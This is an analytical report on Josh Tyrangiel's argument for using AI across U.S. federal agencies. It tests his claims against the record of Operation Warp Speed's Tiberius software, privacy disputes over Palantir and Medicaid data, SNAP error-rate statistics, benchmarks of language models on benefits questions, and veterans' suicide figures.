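# Josh Tyrangiel's case for using AI across the U.S. government

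## What Tyrangiel proposed and how his argument runs

Josh Tyrangiel, an American journalist, argued in a March 2024 Washington Post column that the United States should rebuild whole federal agencies around artificial intelligence. The column was titled "Let AI Remake the Whole U.S. Government (and Save the Country)". His model was Operation Warp Speed, which the U.S. government began in 2020 to develop, make and distribute Covid vaccines quickly. He returned to the subject in May 2026 in a book, *AI for Good*, with more modest expectations and more conditions.

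Before covering AI, Tyrangiel worked in magazines and television, as deputy managing editor of Time, editor of Bloomberg Businessweek and a documentary producer. David Shipley hired him to cover AI soon after taking over the Post's opinion pages, according to News Items' *AI For Good* (2026), the introduction to a podcast with Tyrangiel. Lyceum Agency, which represents him as a speaker, calls him the paper's first AI columnist in *Josh Tyrangiel* and lists five of his Post columns, including one about remaking government. He is now a staff writer at The Atlantic. *AI For Good*, Max Chafkin's New York Times review (2026), traces the book to the columns of 2023 and 2024.

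"AI" covers two rather different things in his argument. One is data integration software, which joins records from many separate systems so that people can search and use them together. The other is the large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and write text or code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made LLMs familiar to the public. LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present a false statement as fact.

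### The argument of March 2024

Tyrangiel made his case in a television interview with Walter Isaacson on 12 March 2024. The steps below follow the PBS transcript, *Josh Tyrangiel* (2024), not the column.

1. A crash program has already worked with AI-driven software. Gustave Perna, the general who oversaw Warp Speed, arrived in Washington with three colonels, no plan and no money. On Tyrangiel's telling he succeeded because software pulled thousands of data sources into one application that people could use to make decisions. Tyrangiel wondered whether the same treatment would work on "entire government functions".
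2. Agencies hold data that language models can turn into answers. Much of it is structured data, meaning information in fixed fields or codes, such as tax records. Tyrangiel granted that LLMs hallucinate. He still thought them ideal for questions about a tax exemption or about SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which is the federal food benefit once called food stamps. Such a service could run at any hour and in any language.
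3. The present system errs so often that AI need only do better. Isaacson cited the column's figure of 44 percent for human error in SNAP decisions, and asked whether AI had to be perfect or just much better than people. Much better would do, Tyrangiel agreed, because the country was defending "a status quo that is not worth defending".
4. The president should therefore set one very large goal with a date on it, and agencies should start with one small use case and learn from it. An AI use case is one application of AI to one agency task, and federal inventories count AI in that unit. Tyrangiel's suggested goal was to halve the number of suicides among veterans within a year. He thought a visible success would also show a nervous public what AI is good for.

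Warp Speed supports less of Tyrangiel's case than the order of his argument suggests. It began two years before ChatGPT, and its software organized data for officials. Its success is evidence about data integration, not about whether a chatbot can tell a family what food benefits it is due. On that question, Tyrangiel relied on the general claim that AI is math and tax rules are math too.

Tyrangiel's own later reporting gives some reason to doubt that inference. Paul Barrett, who discloses that Tyrangiel was once his boss, reviewed the book for Lawfare in *An Optimist’s Account of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He recounts its story of how the nonprofit Khan Academy turned ChatGPT into a school tutor. The model was unreliable at elementary math and invented sources, and fine-tuning fixed some of these faults but caused new hallucinations. The rules of school arithmetic are at least as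 fixed as those of the tax code. Khan Academy was using early models, and Barrett notes that the technology is improving, so the episode is stronger evidence against Tyrangiel's reasoning than against current tools.

The comparison with human error is harder to dismiss, since an agency that wrongly refuses people food can't demand perfection from a replacement. But Tyrangiel gave an error rate only for people. He gave none for an AI system on the same task, saying only that AI could "for sure" do better. He treated risk in much the same way in the column. The National Pulse's *WaPo*, a hostile write-up, quotes him conceding that there is risk and then asking whether it is worse than 18 veterans killing themselves each day. That question is fair only if the program would prevent some of those deaths, because otherwise its risks would be added to them.

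The method also does not match the goal of halving veteran suicides in twelve months. Tyrangiel borrowed the method from software companies, which release something small, watch what happens and change course. The first tool he described was a small one, an automated message that asks veterans how they feel and quickly hands them over to a person if an answer suggests distress. He was clear that the software should not become the counselor. He also wanted veterans and the staff who look after them to have a complete view of each veteran's care. The interview's only link between these tools and the goal is the observation that the country had made and distributed vaccines in six months.

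### Why government does not do it

Tyrangiel first blamed procurement, the rules and processes by which government buys goods and services, including software. People in the software industry say software is never done, because its makers keep changing it as users respond. A civil servant who wants to buy software must therefore ask for approval and money for a product that will never be finished, which is uncomfortable for someone who may have to defend the request in public.

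Tyrangiel credited the next part of the explanation to Jennifer Pahlka, a former U.S. deputy chief technology officer. The procurement rules are tortuous, and public servants are judged on how well they enforce them. They can either follow the rules and get bad software, or take a risk and end up in front of Congress. Each round drives more of the capable people out of government, which leaves fewer to manage the next purchase. The rules pile up because repealing old ones is dull work that earns no credit. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the same point to Tyrangiel more briefly, calling government "the perfect enemy of software".

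Pahlka (2024) had made a related case to a Senate committee two months earlier. She testified in *On Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* that if AI improves public services, the main reason will not be how much or how little the government constrains its use. Agencies could accept heavy constraints and still get bad outcomes. The Niskanen Center, a think tank where she is a senior fellow, offers an example of how sensible rules go wrong. A federal information security law gives software teams about 300 security controls, from which they are supposed to pick those that suit their project. In practice, teams routinely have to implement all 300 before they can release anything. This is a problem of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do, and buying a better AI model would not solve it.

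His other explanation was party politics. He said Democrats avoid the subject because AI might mean fewer federal employees. To him, many Republicans seemed invested in proving government illegitimate, and so did not want to strengthen it. He cited no vote or bill to support either claim. He took the worry about jobs seriously, noting that ending drudgery sounds less attractive to people who support their families by doing it.

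If Tyrangiel is right that neither party in Congress has much reason to help, his remedy will be hard to carry out. A president can announce a goal and protect a nervous official, but Congress writes much of procurement law and approves the funding.

### Who makes the decision

Early in the interview, Tyrangiel said he was proposing that AI organize the information so people could make better decisions about SNAP, not that it make those decisions itself. Later, Isaacson asked whether the public would accept a machine judging whether someone deserves a benefit, with no human to talk to. Tyrangiel said they would "for sure", though he thought it would take a couple of years to happen everywhere.

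The two answers are compatible, but only barely, because one describes what he recommended and the other what he expected people to tolerate. His example of what people would tolerate was taxes, where calculation matters more than judgment. He forecast that within three years the big tax-preparation services would use AI to do their customers' returns, and suggested that the government might run one central system to spare people the expense. But Isaacson had asked about what people deserve, and Tyrangiel never said where he would draw the line between calculation and judgment.

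The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who reviews what the AI produces before it takes effect. Having a caseworker properly review every file uses up much of the time the AI saves, but if nobody does, a family that the system wrongly turns down has to discover the mistake and fight it.

In 2026, an interviewer for Vital City, a New York publication, described a decision that takes 20 or 25 steps, in which the AI goes wrong at step 17. The interviewer asked how anyone would know without checking every step, and what the AI would be for if people did check every step. Tyrangiel replied that the question assumed a perfect human system, and that AI will always make some errors but can still reduce them. There he gave a reason to adopt a system with a lower error rate, but he didn't say who would catch the error in a particular file.

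The example he gave next is better than the reply. He proposed a portal where people applying for city permits could test their paperwork before submitting it. If the software misses a problem, an official still reads the application, and if it raises a false alarm, the applicant loses a little time. Mistakes in food benefits or psychiatric care do more harm.

### The rules he wanted alongside

Tyrangiel wanted the government to regulate AI while adopting it, and above all to pass privacy law. In March 2024 the United States had no federal digital privacy law, only a patchwork of state laws. He hoped for basic legislation by the end of that year, and cited deepfakes as an example of what can damage people's lives and their trust in AI.

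He relayed two other ideas with less commitment. One was to regulate training data to prevent AI systems from discriminating and developers from taking creators' work without permission. The other was to track who holds advanced chips, somewhat as governments track uranium. Anyone planning serious harm with AI would need enormous computing power, and chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. When Isaacson suggested that light regulation might explain America's lead, Tyrangiel wasn't sure the lead existed, and pointed to China and to Abu Dhabi's state-run language model.

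Tyrangiel admired President Biden's executive order on AI, which directed departments to work out how the technology would affect them, but he thought it wasn't ambitious enough. He wrote that the vision remained "so small compared with the possibilities", as quoted by The National Pulse.

In the interview, Tyrangiel proposed no rules for the agencies themselves. Private people and companies make most deepfakes. A complete view of a veteran's care, or a central AI for taxes, would make sensitive records easier for officials to access, and Tyrangiel did not say which officials should see them or for what purposes.

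### What he had changed by 2026

By the time the book came out, Tyrangiel was describing AI's gains much more modestly. In a second interview with Isaacson, PBS's *AI for Good?* (2026), he talked about the Cleveland Clinic, where software warns doctors that a patient may have sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, and other software predicts when beds will come free. He called such improvements "evolutionary", which Isaacson said he found somewhat disappointing. When the economist Melissa Kearney made a similar observation in June, Tyrangiel replied that the idea that AI must be revolutionary comes from laboratories with products to sell, according to Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways From “AI for Good”* (2026). Two years earlier, he had called for a moonshot himself. He told Isaacson that small steps would still lead to large changes before long.

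He also set firmer conditions. At the Aspen event he said that AI should add to human judgment, not replace it, and that its designers must leave room for people to oversee its output. He wanted the professionals who do the work to lead, since they know better than AI specialists where it goes wrong. He said people should stay involved because models learn from a record of the past, while what people want keeps changing. He told Vital City that software can compare a permit application with the law but cannot walk the street, so an employee's discretion becomes more valuable as the drudgery goes away. These remarks clarify most of what the 2024 interview left open about who he wants to make decisions.

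Tyrangiel also came to admire a different group of people, an "AI counterculture" of doctors, teachers and civil servants who want to fix institutions. He contrasts them with technologists who are happy to break institutions. The description comes from an excerpt of the book that The Atlantic published as *The Secret to Understanding AI* and the site Writing Partners reposted.

Tyrangiel kept his argument from human error. Barrett quotes his book's line about a sepsis alarm that goes off too often, "AI does not have to be perfect to be useful", and accepts it as reasonable. Tyrangiel had grown more worried about jobs. In 2024, most of the economists he spoke to expected no dramatic change for three to five years. In 2026, he reported that some younger economists thought serious disruption might arrive within three to five years, though he agreed with Isaacson that it had not yet appeared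 in the data.

Tyrangiel's largest revision to his argument concerns political will. He told PBS in 2026 that good technology is not enough because "you still actually have to want to have a government", and that otherwise AI can destroy as much as it produces. In 2024 he had treated Republican hostility to government as a reason nothing was happening. Then came the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk first led. *Everything You've Heard About AI Is Missing the Point*, his summary of the book, uses DOGE as its example of AI being used to dismantle public services. He now saw leaders who don't want government to work as a danger as well as a cause of delay.

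The 2024 version of the proposal began with a president, who can at least push money and people toward a goal. The 2026 version begins with frontline staff. A chemistry teacher can try out an AI tool the night before class, but a SNAP caseworker with a good idea still has to get it through procurement.

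## The precedent: Operation Warp Speed and the privacy objection

Tyrangiel's interest in AI began with a late-night YouTube video of General Perna, according to Simon & Schuster, which published his book. Tyrangiel told PBS in 2024 that Perna's software had to take in data from drug makers, truckers, state agencies and health care providers. As an example, he said a company could make all the vaccine it liked, but there might be no vials to put it in unless someone knew how much plastic the country was producing. By Barrett's account of the book, military officers worked with Palantir, a company that sells data integration software to governments and businesses, to build a dashboard that tracked such materials.

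Perna has given a different account of the funding. He told Defense News in *What the Army can learn from Operation Warp Speed* (2022) that he had "absolute priority and resources" under both presidents he served and got funding when he needed it. "No money" may fairly describe his first days in Washington, but it doesn't describe the program. The health department funded three vaccine companies in March and April 2020, before Warp Speed existed, according to *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

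Perna's account of how he got his software also bears on Tyrangiel's complaint about procurement. The team built it from scratch. There was competition for the work, but Perna didn't spend five years writing requirements or wait for a phased budget. So Warp Speed got good software quickly because the usual process didn't apply, which isn't evidence that an agency still bound by that process could do the same.

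### What the software did

The system, called Tiberius, came into full use over Labor Day weekend in 2020, about three months before the first vaccinations. It drew on the census, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) Vaccine Tracking System, and commercial logistics companies, according to *Tiberius Platform Aids COVID-19 Logistics, Delivery*, from the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses). It combined data on manufacturing, supplies, state plans, deliveries, vaccinations, and the kits of needles and syringes that went with each shipment.

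Every week, Tiberius worked out how many doses each place would get. According to VentureBeat's *COVID-19 vaccine distribution algorithms may cement health care inequalities*, manufacturers reported their supply on Thursday, Tiberius ran the allocation on Friday, states finalized their orders on Saturday and deliveries arrived on Monday.

In the Department of War's *Pro Rata Vaccine Distribution is Fair, Equitable*, Deacon Maddox, the program's chief of plans, described the calculation as simple. Staff entered an estimate of the coming supply, adjusted for risk. The system set aside about 5 percent as a safety stock and divided the rest in proportion to adult population. If the estimate were 8 million doses, 7.6 million would be left to divide, and a state with 3 percent of the country's adults would get 228,000. Officials then made some exceptions, such as giving extra doses to states where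 tribal health centers had chosen to get their vaccine from the state.

States decided which hospitals and clinics would get their doses, and the system passed those decisions to the distributors. Users could also see, by zip code, where priority groups such as nursing home residents lived. Perna could see how much vaccine each factory and distribution site had, and where people weren't using it.

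The allocation isn't strictly AI, since a spreadsheet could do it, and the term "AI" or "machine learning" appears in neither of the department's accounts. Tiberius also had planning tools for states, some of which may have been more sophisticated, but officials described almost entirely data integration. The integration was still useful. Perna said no earlier American system could follow a vaccine from the factory to the patient. An agency with records scattered across old systems could benefit from similar work.

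### The first weeks

The dashboard did not prevent an embarrassing failure in December 2020. In 51 of the 55 jurisdictions for which GAO had data, the second weekly allocation of Pfizer's vaccine was more than 25 percent smaller than the first. Moderna's second allocation was about 65 percent smaller in 54 of the 55. Washington State's governor said his state was getting 40 percent fewer doses than projected, according to KFF Health News' *Operation Warp Speed chief takes blame for vaccine distribution error*.

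Perna apologized. "I failed," he told reporters, as quoted in WHYY's *General sorry for ‘miscommunication’ over vaccine shipments*. Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief scientific adviser, explained that officials had assumed they could ship doses as soon as manufacturers released them, when there was a two-day lag. As a result, they had applied a sound allocation method to the wrong number of doses.

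Officials had also missed a larger problem. They didn't know that Pfizer was more than a month behind its delivery schedule, according to an NPR analysis carried by Michigan Public (2021). GAO's audit suggests this was because Pfizer had sold doses in advance but took no development money, which left officials with less insight into its production. The government had helped pay for development at the other five vaccine companies, and they let officials into their factories. Officials needed that kind of access because a dashboard can show only what someone has agreed or been required to report.

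By December 30 the program had shipped about 12.4 million doses, against the 300 million that the Trump administration had promised by January, according to Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021). Better software could not have closed that gap. Supply rose because manufacturing increased. GAO reports that releases went from an average of 8 million doses a week up to mid-February to 24 million a week from late February to late March.

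State officials also complained about Tiberius itself. The New York Times reported their complaints in February 2021, in an article San Jose Inside reprinted as *Where do coronavirus vaccine doses go and who gets them?* Michelle Fiscus, who ran Tennessee's immunization program, called the setup "so cumbersome". Her team had at first planned deliveries with pink and yellow sticky notes on a big paper map. Some states said that they had received fewer doses than the system allotted, or that it had canceled orders without telling them. The health department replied that 99.9 percent of state orders had arrived on schedule, which could be true even if the states were right, because canceled orders would not count as late.

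Some of the trouble came from policy. Dividing doses by adult population was easy to explain, but the first doses were meant for health workers and people in long-term care. The Pulitzer Center pointed out that those groups made up more than 10 percent of adults in Washington, D.C., New York and Ohio, against about 7.5 percent nationally, so these places started at a disadvantage. In January the health secretary announced a new formula, based on how many doses a state had used and how many older residents it had. A month later, officials said they would allocate by adult population after all. Until late January, states could see their allocations only one week ahead.

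None of this makes Warp Speed a failure, since providers had given about 147.8 million doses by March 27, 2021. But it makes the story more complicated than Tyrangiel's version, in which the answer "turns out" to be software.

### What else the program had

By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion. Between March and November 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work, it awarded an estimated $12.8 billion for vaccine development and an initial 600 million doses. It backed six candidates in case some failed. GAO found in an earlier audit that companies ran some trial phases in parallel. The Food and Drug Administration could authorize a vaccine for emergency use before licensing it.

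Data could reveal a shortage like the one in Tyrangiel's plastic example, but getting the supplies took a legal power. The program had the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders at the front of a supplier's queue. Perna used it 19 times. Most of the companies told GAO that this had helped keep their supplies coming, but officials reported that makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine, were starting to get crowded out.

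The Army Corps of Engineers supported factory upgrades, and military staff filled in as quality inspectors at one plant while it recruited its own. FedEx and UPS, normally rivals, delivered to more than 70,000 sites. Everyone involved was working toward a single, countable product with a deadline. General Perna gave that deadline as January 2021 in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for General Gustave F. Perna* (2020).

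Few of these conditions apply to a tax agency or a benefits office. Congress could provide the money. It could also follow Warp Speed's example of backing six candidates by paying several firms to build competing tools and dropping the ones that don't work, which may be the program's most transferable idea. The emergency powers don't carry over, because a priority order can't produce an experienced caseworker. An agency also can't easily treat its work as a single product, because tax returns vary in a way that doses of a vaccine don't, and an official who wants to know whether a decision was right has to look at the file again.

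The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has its own legal limits. In an account of a visit to the agency's commissioner, which Writing Partners reposted, Tyrangiel himself notes that the IRS can't simply replace employees with AI because of rules about "inherently governmental" functions, and that it must serve all taxpayers equally.

Operation Warp Speed was also temporary. The health department took over sole responsibility for the vaccine work at the start of 2022, and GAO warned in *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) that the department had not dealt with the loss of the Defense Department's specialists. A program can borrow talented people for an emergency, but ongoing services such as tax filing need them every year.

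Warp Speed was run only once, with Tiberius, so it is also hard to tell how much any single ingredient contributed. The closest comparison is Pfizer. Officials could see less of its production than of any other company's, yet its vaccine was the first to be authorized, although it had the security of a $1.95 billion advance order. That suggests the software mattered more for distributing vaccines than for making them. So Warp Speed is decent evidence that the government can join data quickly when it has money, authority and a deadline, but weak evidence that joining data would produce similar results without them.

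### Privacy and Palantir

Tiberius received data with names and other identifying details already removed. The 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit that published an account of the system in 2020, also says Tiberius held no personal health information. A tax agency can't copy that design, because it can't assess a return without knowing whose it is, and a complete view of a veteran's care would need that veteran's medical records. Tiberius was built to avoid the privacy problem, so the precedent does almost nothing to help Tyrangiel answer the privacy objection.

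The vaccination campaign did run into the problem elsewhere. The CDC asked states to share the names, birth dates, ethnicities and addresses of people who got vaccinated, though not their Social Security numbers, according to ABA Journal's *CDC plans to collect data on vaccine recipients, leading to privacy concerns*. Public health officials wanted to know which communities were lagging in vaccination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tracking the Vaccinated by Name, Race Challenges Privacy Laws* (2021). Most states agreed, but Minnesota refused to send personal information. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, predicted that immigration authorities would use the data to deport people and said the request could scare undocumented immigrants away from vaccination, The Hill reported.

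This worry is greater with Palantir, the company behind the vaccine dashboard, because it also supplies software for the Trump administration's immigration enforcement. Barrett raises this objection in Lawfare and notes that the company has been criticized for enabling government surveillance. Many people, he writes, would not consider Palantir an example of "AI for good". The book dismisses that discussion as "kind of trivial", which Barrett calls a misstep.

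Tyrangiel had discussed Palantir at more length with PBS in May 2026, several weeks before Barrett's review came out, and called its work "almost comically dull". Its chief architect had described its staff to him as plumbers and "the mole people of Silicon Valley", who clean up data and present it on dashboards. Tyrangiel attributed the hostility toward the company mostly to personalities and image. He said the left dislikes Peter Thiel, the co-founder who backs Trump, the right resents the company for challenging established defense contractors, and the name comes from the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*.

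The plumbing comparison is probably an accurate description of the work, and it fits Tiberius well, but it fails as a defense because what matters is the data the software carries. Tyrangiel's own 2024 column, in a passage quoted by The National Pulse, praised a Palantir system in Ukraine that combines satellite views with "weapons data". That may be a good cause, but the consequences for the people targeted are serious.

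Tyrangiel gave a better answer when Isaacson raised the use of street cameras and facial recognition in New Orleans, which Isaacson attributed to Palantir. He agreed that such uses cause a backlash. If nobody tells people why a system might be good for them and for society, he said, their "completely understandable reaction" is to want none of it. He thought institutions had earned the public's distrust. He also admitted that his reasoning was circular, because AI is supposed to help restore trust in government, but people need to trust the government before they will accept the AI. He said of this circle that "we better figure out how to stop it somewhere".

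This is a serious response to the objection, but it assumes that the data will be used only for the purpose people are told about at the start. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, is an example of how that purpose can change. In July 2025, under an agreement it did not announce, the agency that runs Medicaid gave the Department of Homeland Security daily access to the personal data of all 77 million enrollees, including home addresses and Social Security numbers. A lawsuit followed, and the health department later got permission to resume sharing some of the data, according to MyAttorneyUSA's *HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data* (2026). Cuomo had worried about vaccination records rather than Medicaid data, but he had predicted this second use.

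Changing the supplier would not solve this, because officials decide who may search the database, whichever company builds it. In that respect, Tyrangiel has a point that arguments about Thiel miss the main issue. Palantir also worked with the Cleveland Clinic on the bed-prediction software, which reads patients' health records, and Tyrangiel reports that emergency room waits fell by 90 minutes. His example is more reassuring than a federal database would be, because the clinic uses patients' records to run the hospital they are in.

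Federal law puts some limits on reuse. The Privacy Act of 1974 governs the records that federal agencies keep on individuals, so Tyrangiel's complaint that the United States had no federal digital privacy law was right only about a general statute. An agency needs a person's written consent to disclose their records, unless an exception applies. One exception covers any "routine use" compatible with the reason for collecting the record, if the agency publishes a notice of it. Another covers law enforcement, if the head of the agency that wants the records asks in writing. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out many of the people immigration officials are looking for. Tax returns have stronger protection under a separate law, which has its own exceptions. Law Commentary's *CDC to Collect Data on Vaccine Recipients, States Push Back* reports that the CDC read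 health privacy law as allowing it to collect the vaccination data to control disease.

An agency can bind itself more tightly by contract. The CDC's *Jurisdiction Immunization and Vaccine Administration Data Agreement* set out which data the agency needed and who could see or share it. Tyrangiel has not said whether he wants a similar agreement for benefits or veterans' records, who would enforce it, or what should happen when a new administration wants to change the terms.

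He has practical reasons to care about this, apart from civil liberties. Immigration advocates warned that the Medicaid disclosure could alarm people seeking emergency care for themselves or their children. An agency's error rate doesn't include people who are too frightened to apply for a benefit, so the rate could fall while the agency reaches fewer of the people it is supposed to help.

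## The statistics: food-benefit errors and veterans' suicides

Tyrangiel told PBS that people get 44 percent of SNAP eligibility decisions wrong, which misdescribes a real government figure. The number matches the case and procedural error rate that the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, calculated for fiscal year 2022. That rate covers only cases in which a state denied, suspended or ended a household's benefits, so it excludes approvals.

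The error rate also includes more than wrong decisions. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that a case counts as an error if the state sent its notice late, worded it unclearly or skipped a required step, even if the household was ineligible. In fiscal 2023 the rate was 44.5 percent, but the decision was inaccurate in only 17 percent of cases. Notices were inaccurate in 18 percent and hard to understand in 15 percent, and one notice could have both faults.

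Tyrangiel may have got the figure from Pahlka's Senate testimony. She said that one in six SNAP determinations was "substantively incorrect", and that the rate was 44 percent if you counted procedural errors. She also called the status quo "frankly not worth protecting", which is close to the phrase he used later. In the interview, he gave the larger number without saying that it included procedural errors.

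### How far apart the two readings are

Suppose a state makes 1,000 SNAP decisions. The result depends on how many go against the household, so the table uses two values for that number. It applies the rounded rates of 44 percent for any error and 17 percent for a wrong decision.

| | 300 decisions go against the household | 600 decisions go against the household |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, as Tyrangiel described the rate | 440 | 440 |
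| Denials and cut-offs with any error, as USDA defines it | 132 | 264 |
| Denials and cut-offs where the decision was wrong | 51 | 102 |

The higher value is plausible. Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East studied about a decade of one state's records and found that the state denied nearly two in three new SNAP applications, according to *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, from the think tank Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

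For households that do receive benefits, USDA uses a separate measure, the payment error rate. It is a share of dollars, so a household overpaid by $200 counts as much as ten households overpaid by $20. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of that and underpayments 1.33, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*. In fiscal 2024, the payment error rate was 10.93 percent, USDA (2025) reported, while the case and procedural error rate was 43.81 percent.

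A state can have a high case and procedural error rate but a low payment error rate. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), the state-by-state list for fiscal 2024, gives Utah a case and procedural error rate of 67.15 percent. Utah's payment error rate a year later was 5.54 percent, among the lowest in the country.

Like Tyrangiel, the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) misreads the larger figure. It carefully explains the difference between the two measures, but then writes that in 14 states more than half of eligible applicants and participants "have been wrongfully denied" or cut off. The rate doesn't show that, because it includes correct denials with bad paperwork.

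Tyrangiel's complaint still holds after the correction, because wrongly refusing or cutting off people in one case out of six is a poor record when the benefit is food. But the correction raises the standard that AI has to beat. A system that wrongly refused 30 percent of the people it turned down would look like a great improvement on 44 percent, yet it would be much worse than the caseworkers.

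In the state list, South Dakota's rate was 7.07 percent and Georgia's was 82.30 percent, though both run the same federal program with human staff. South Dakota is small and probably has an easier caseload, but a gap that wide suggests that some states could improve a lot without new technology by fixing their notices and procedures.

Both official error rates miss a large group of people. FRAC points out that if an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state can record a proper denial for failure to complete it. Cook, Cox and East found that 35 percent of new applications in the state they studied were denied for procedural reasons, almost as many as were approved. A service that answers questions at any hour, in any language, might do the most good for these applicants, though neither error rate would necessarily show the improvement.

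### How language models do on SNAP questions

When Tyrangiel said in March 2024 that an AI system could do better than people "for sure", widely used models were getting a basic SNAP question wrong. In Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*, Guarino describes a test question about asset limits, the caps that some states put on a household's savings. GPT-3.5 replied that having $10,000 in the bank might make someone ineligible, although 37 states and Washington, D.C., have no such limit. Models improved quickly on this one question, and later ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, answered it correctly and listed the 13 states that do have a limit.

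Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is a much broader test. SNAP experts helped write and check 459 scenarios, and the published scores use 230 of them. One AI model plays a client, the model under test answers, and a third model grades the conversation against about seven criteria per question. As of October 12, 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.93 percent of the criteria, up from 68.1 percent for the leader in June.

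The score is the share of criteria met, not the share of questions answered correctly, so an answer can meet six of seven criteria and still omit a deadline that a family must meet to keep its benefits. On a sample that experts also marked, the grading model's marks matched theirs 80.6 percent of the time. The model failed answers that the experts had passed about twice as often as it passed answers they had failed, so the published scores may be slightly too low.

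The results also bear on Tyrangiel's idea that benefit rules are structured data a model can simply put into words. In June, models averaged 28.2 percent when they could neither search the web nor ask the client anything. Web search alone raised the average to 32.7 percent, while letting models ask follow-up questions raised it to 52.7 percent. Much of the information a model needs has to come from the client, and some of the rest isn't public. When asked how long leftover benefits stay on a card in Missouri, one model correctly answered nine months. It couldn't establish whether a purchase restarts that period, because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password, so it sensibly advised the client to assume the stricter rule.

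Vals AI concluded in June that general-purpose AI was not yet a reliable source of information about SNAP. A tool with access to an agency's own manuals could probably do better, and is closer to what Tyrangiel proposed. But Vals AI compared the models with one another, not with caseworkers, so its test can't show whether any of them does better than a person.

### What happens when a person makes the decision

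Tyrangiel said he preferred to have AI inform a human decision. In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested something close to that. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits, and gave each 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 percent.

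| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 57.1% |
| 80–93% correct | 73.2% |
| 96–100% correct | 76.3% |

This study is the best evidence for Tyrangiel's position. Good chatbot suggestions raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and even the poor chatbots helped on average. But the researchers chose difficult questions, asked people not to look anything up, and tested nonprofit staff who have to know a dozen or more programs, so the 49 percent figure isn't an estimate of how often state agencies get cases wrong.

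The study also found two problems with relying on a human reviewer. On the questions that caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds, because people who would have been right on their own accepted it. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored only 65 percent, against 22 percent without one, because they often rejected correct advice. They would have scored 100 percent by accepting every suggestion. A human reviewer can therefore add errors as well as catch them, and an agency can't predict how well caseworkers will do with a chatbot from the chatbot's score alone.

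Unlike those two tests, *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) had a model decide cases. In its benchmark, the model questions a user and then determines which of several overlapping benefits that person qualifies for. GPT-4o scored 35.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls when a system misses eligible people or wrongly includes others. GPT-4o is now so old that its score is a poor guide to current systems. To support his argument, Tyrangiel would need a comparison of a current AI system with state eligibility workers on the same files, which none of these studies provides.

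States are going ahead anyway. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some are introducing chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. The nonprofit Code for America (2026) is working with Anthropic on tools that answer caseworkers' policy questions, review documents and draft plain-language letters. The letters may be the most promising use, since many official errors are faulty notices. Ho, Martin and colleagues cite a bolder example, a state agency's claim that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules" and cleared a huge backlog in a month.

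Automating clear rules has already gone badly in Michigan, even though it sounds safe. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It compared workers' records with employers' and sent questionnaires to people whose records didn't match. If they didn't reply in time, it could find them guilty of fraud with no human review. The state later re-examined more than 22,000 of these automated findings and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. By then it had seized wages and tax refunds. MiDAS used fixed rules and was not a language model, so its error rate is not a guide to how a newer system would perform.

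### Veterans' suicides

Tyrangiel's other figure, 18 veterans' suicides a day, is sound. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) counted 6,407 in 2022, or 17.6 a day, in its 2024 annual report. His rounded figure comes to 6,570 a year, so halving the rate would mean 3,285 fewer deaths a year.

A tool that reached only the VA's own patients could not meet that goal. Roughly 60 percent of the veterans who die by suicide have not used VA health care recently. If the other 40 percent are patients, they account for about 2,630 of the 6,570 deaths, and saving all of them would still fall more than 600 short of the goal. Both of Tyrangiel's suggestions, the automated check-in and the complete view of a veteran's care, depend on a relationship with the VA that most veterans who die by suicide don't have.

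Tyrangiel supported his case for change with ProPublica's reporting on the VA inspector general's investigations, which he said showed staff frequently misdiagnosing or ignoring signs of distress. Such investigations tend to begin where something may have gone wrong, so they can show that failures happen and why, but not how often they happen across millions of patients. One cause he named was staff losing track of who has what condition. Joining records could plausibly reduce that problem, with some loss of privacy.

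The VA was already using a model to predict suicide risk when Tyrangiel made his proposal, though he didn't mention it in the interview. The program, REACH VET, began in 2017. Each month a statistical model estimates patients' suicide risk from their health records and flags the 0.1 percent at highest risk at each facility. A coordinator alerts each patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient. Tyrangiel recommends a similar arrangement, in which a model identifies people and a clinician decides what to do.

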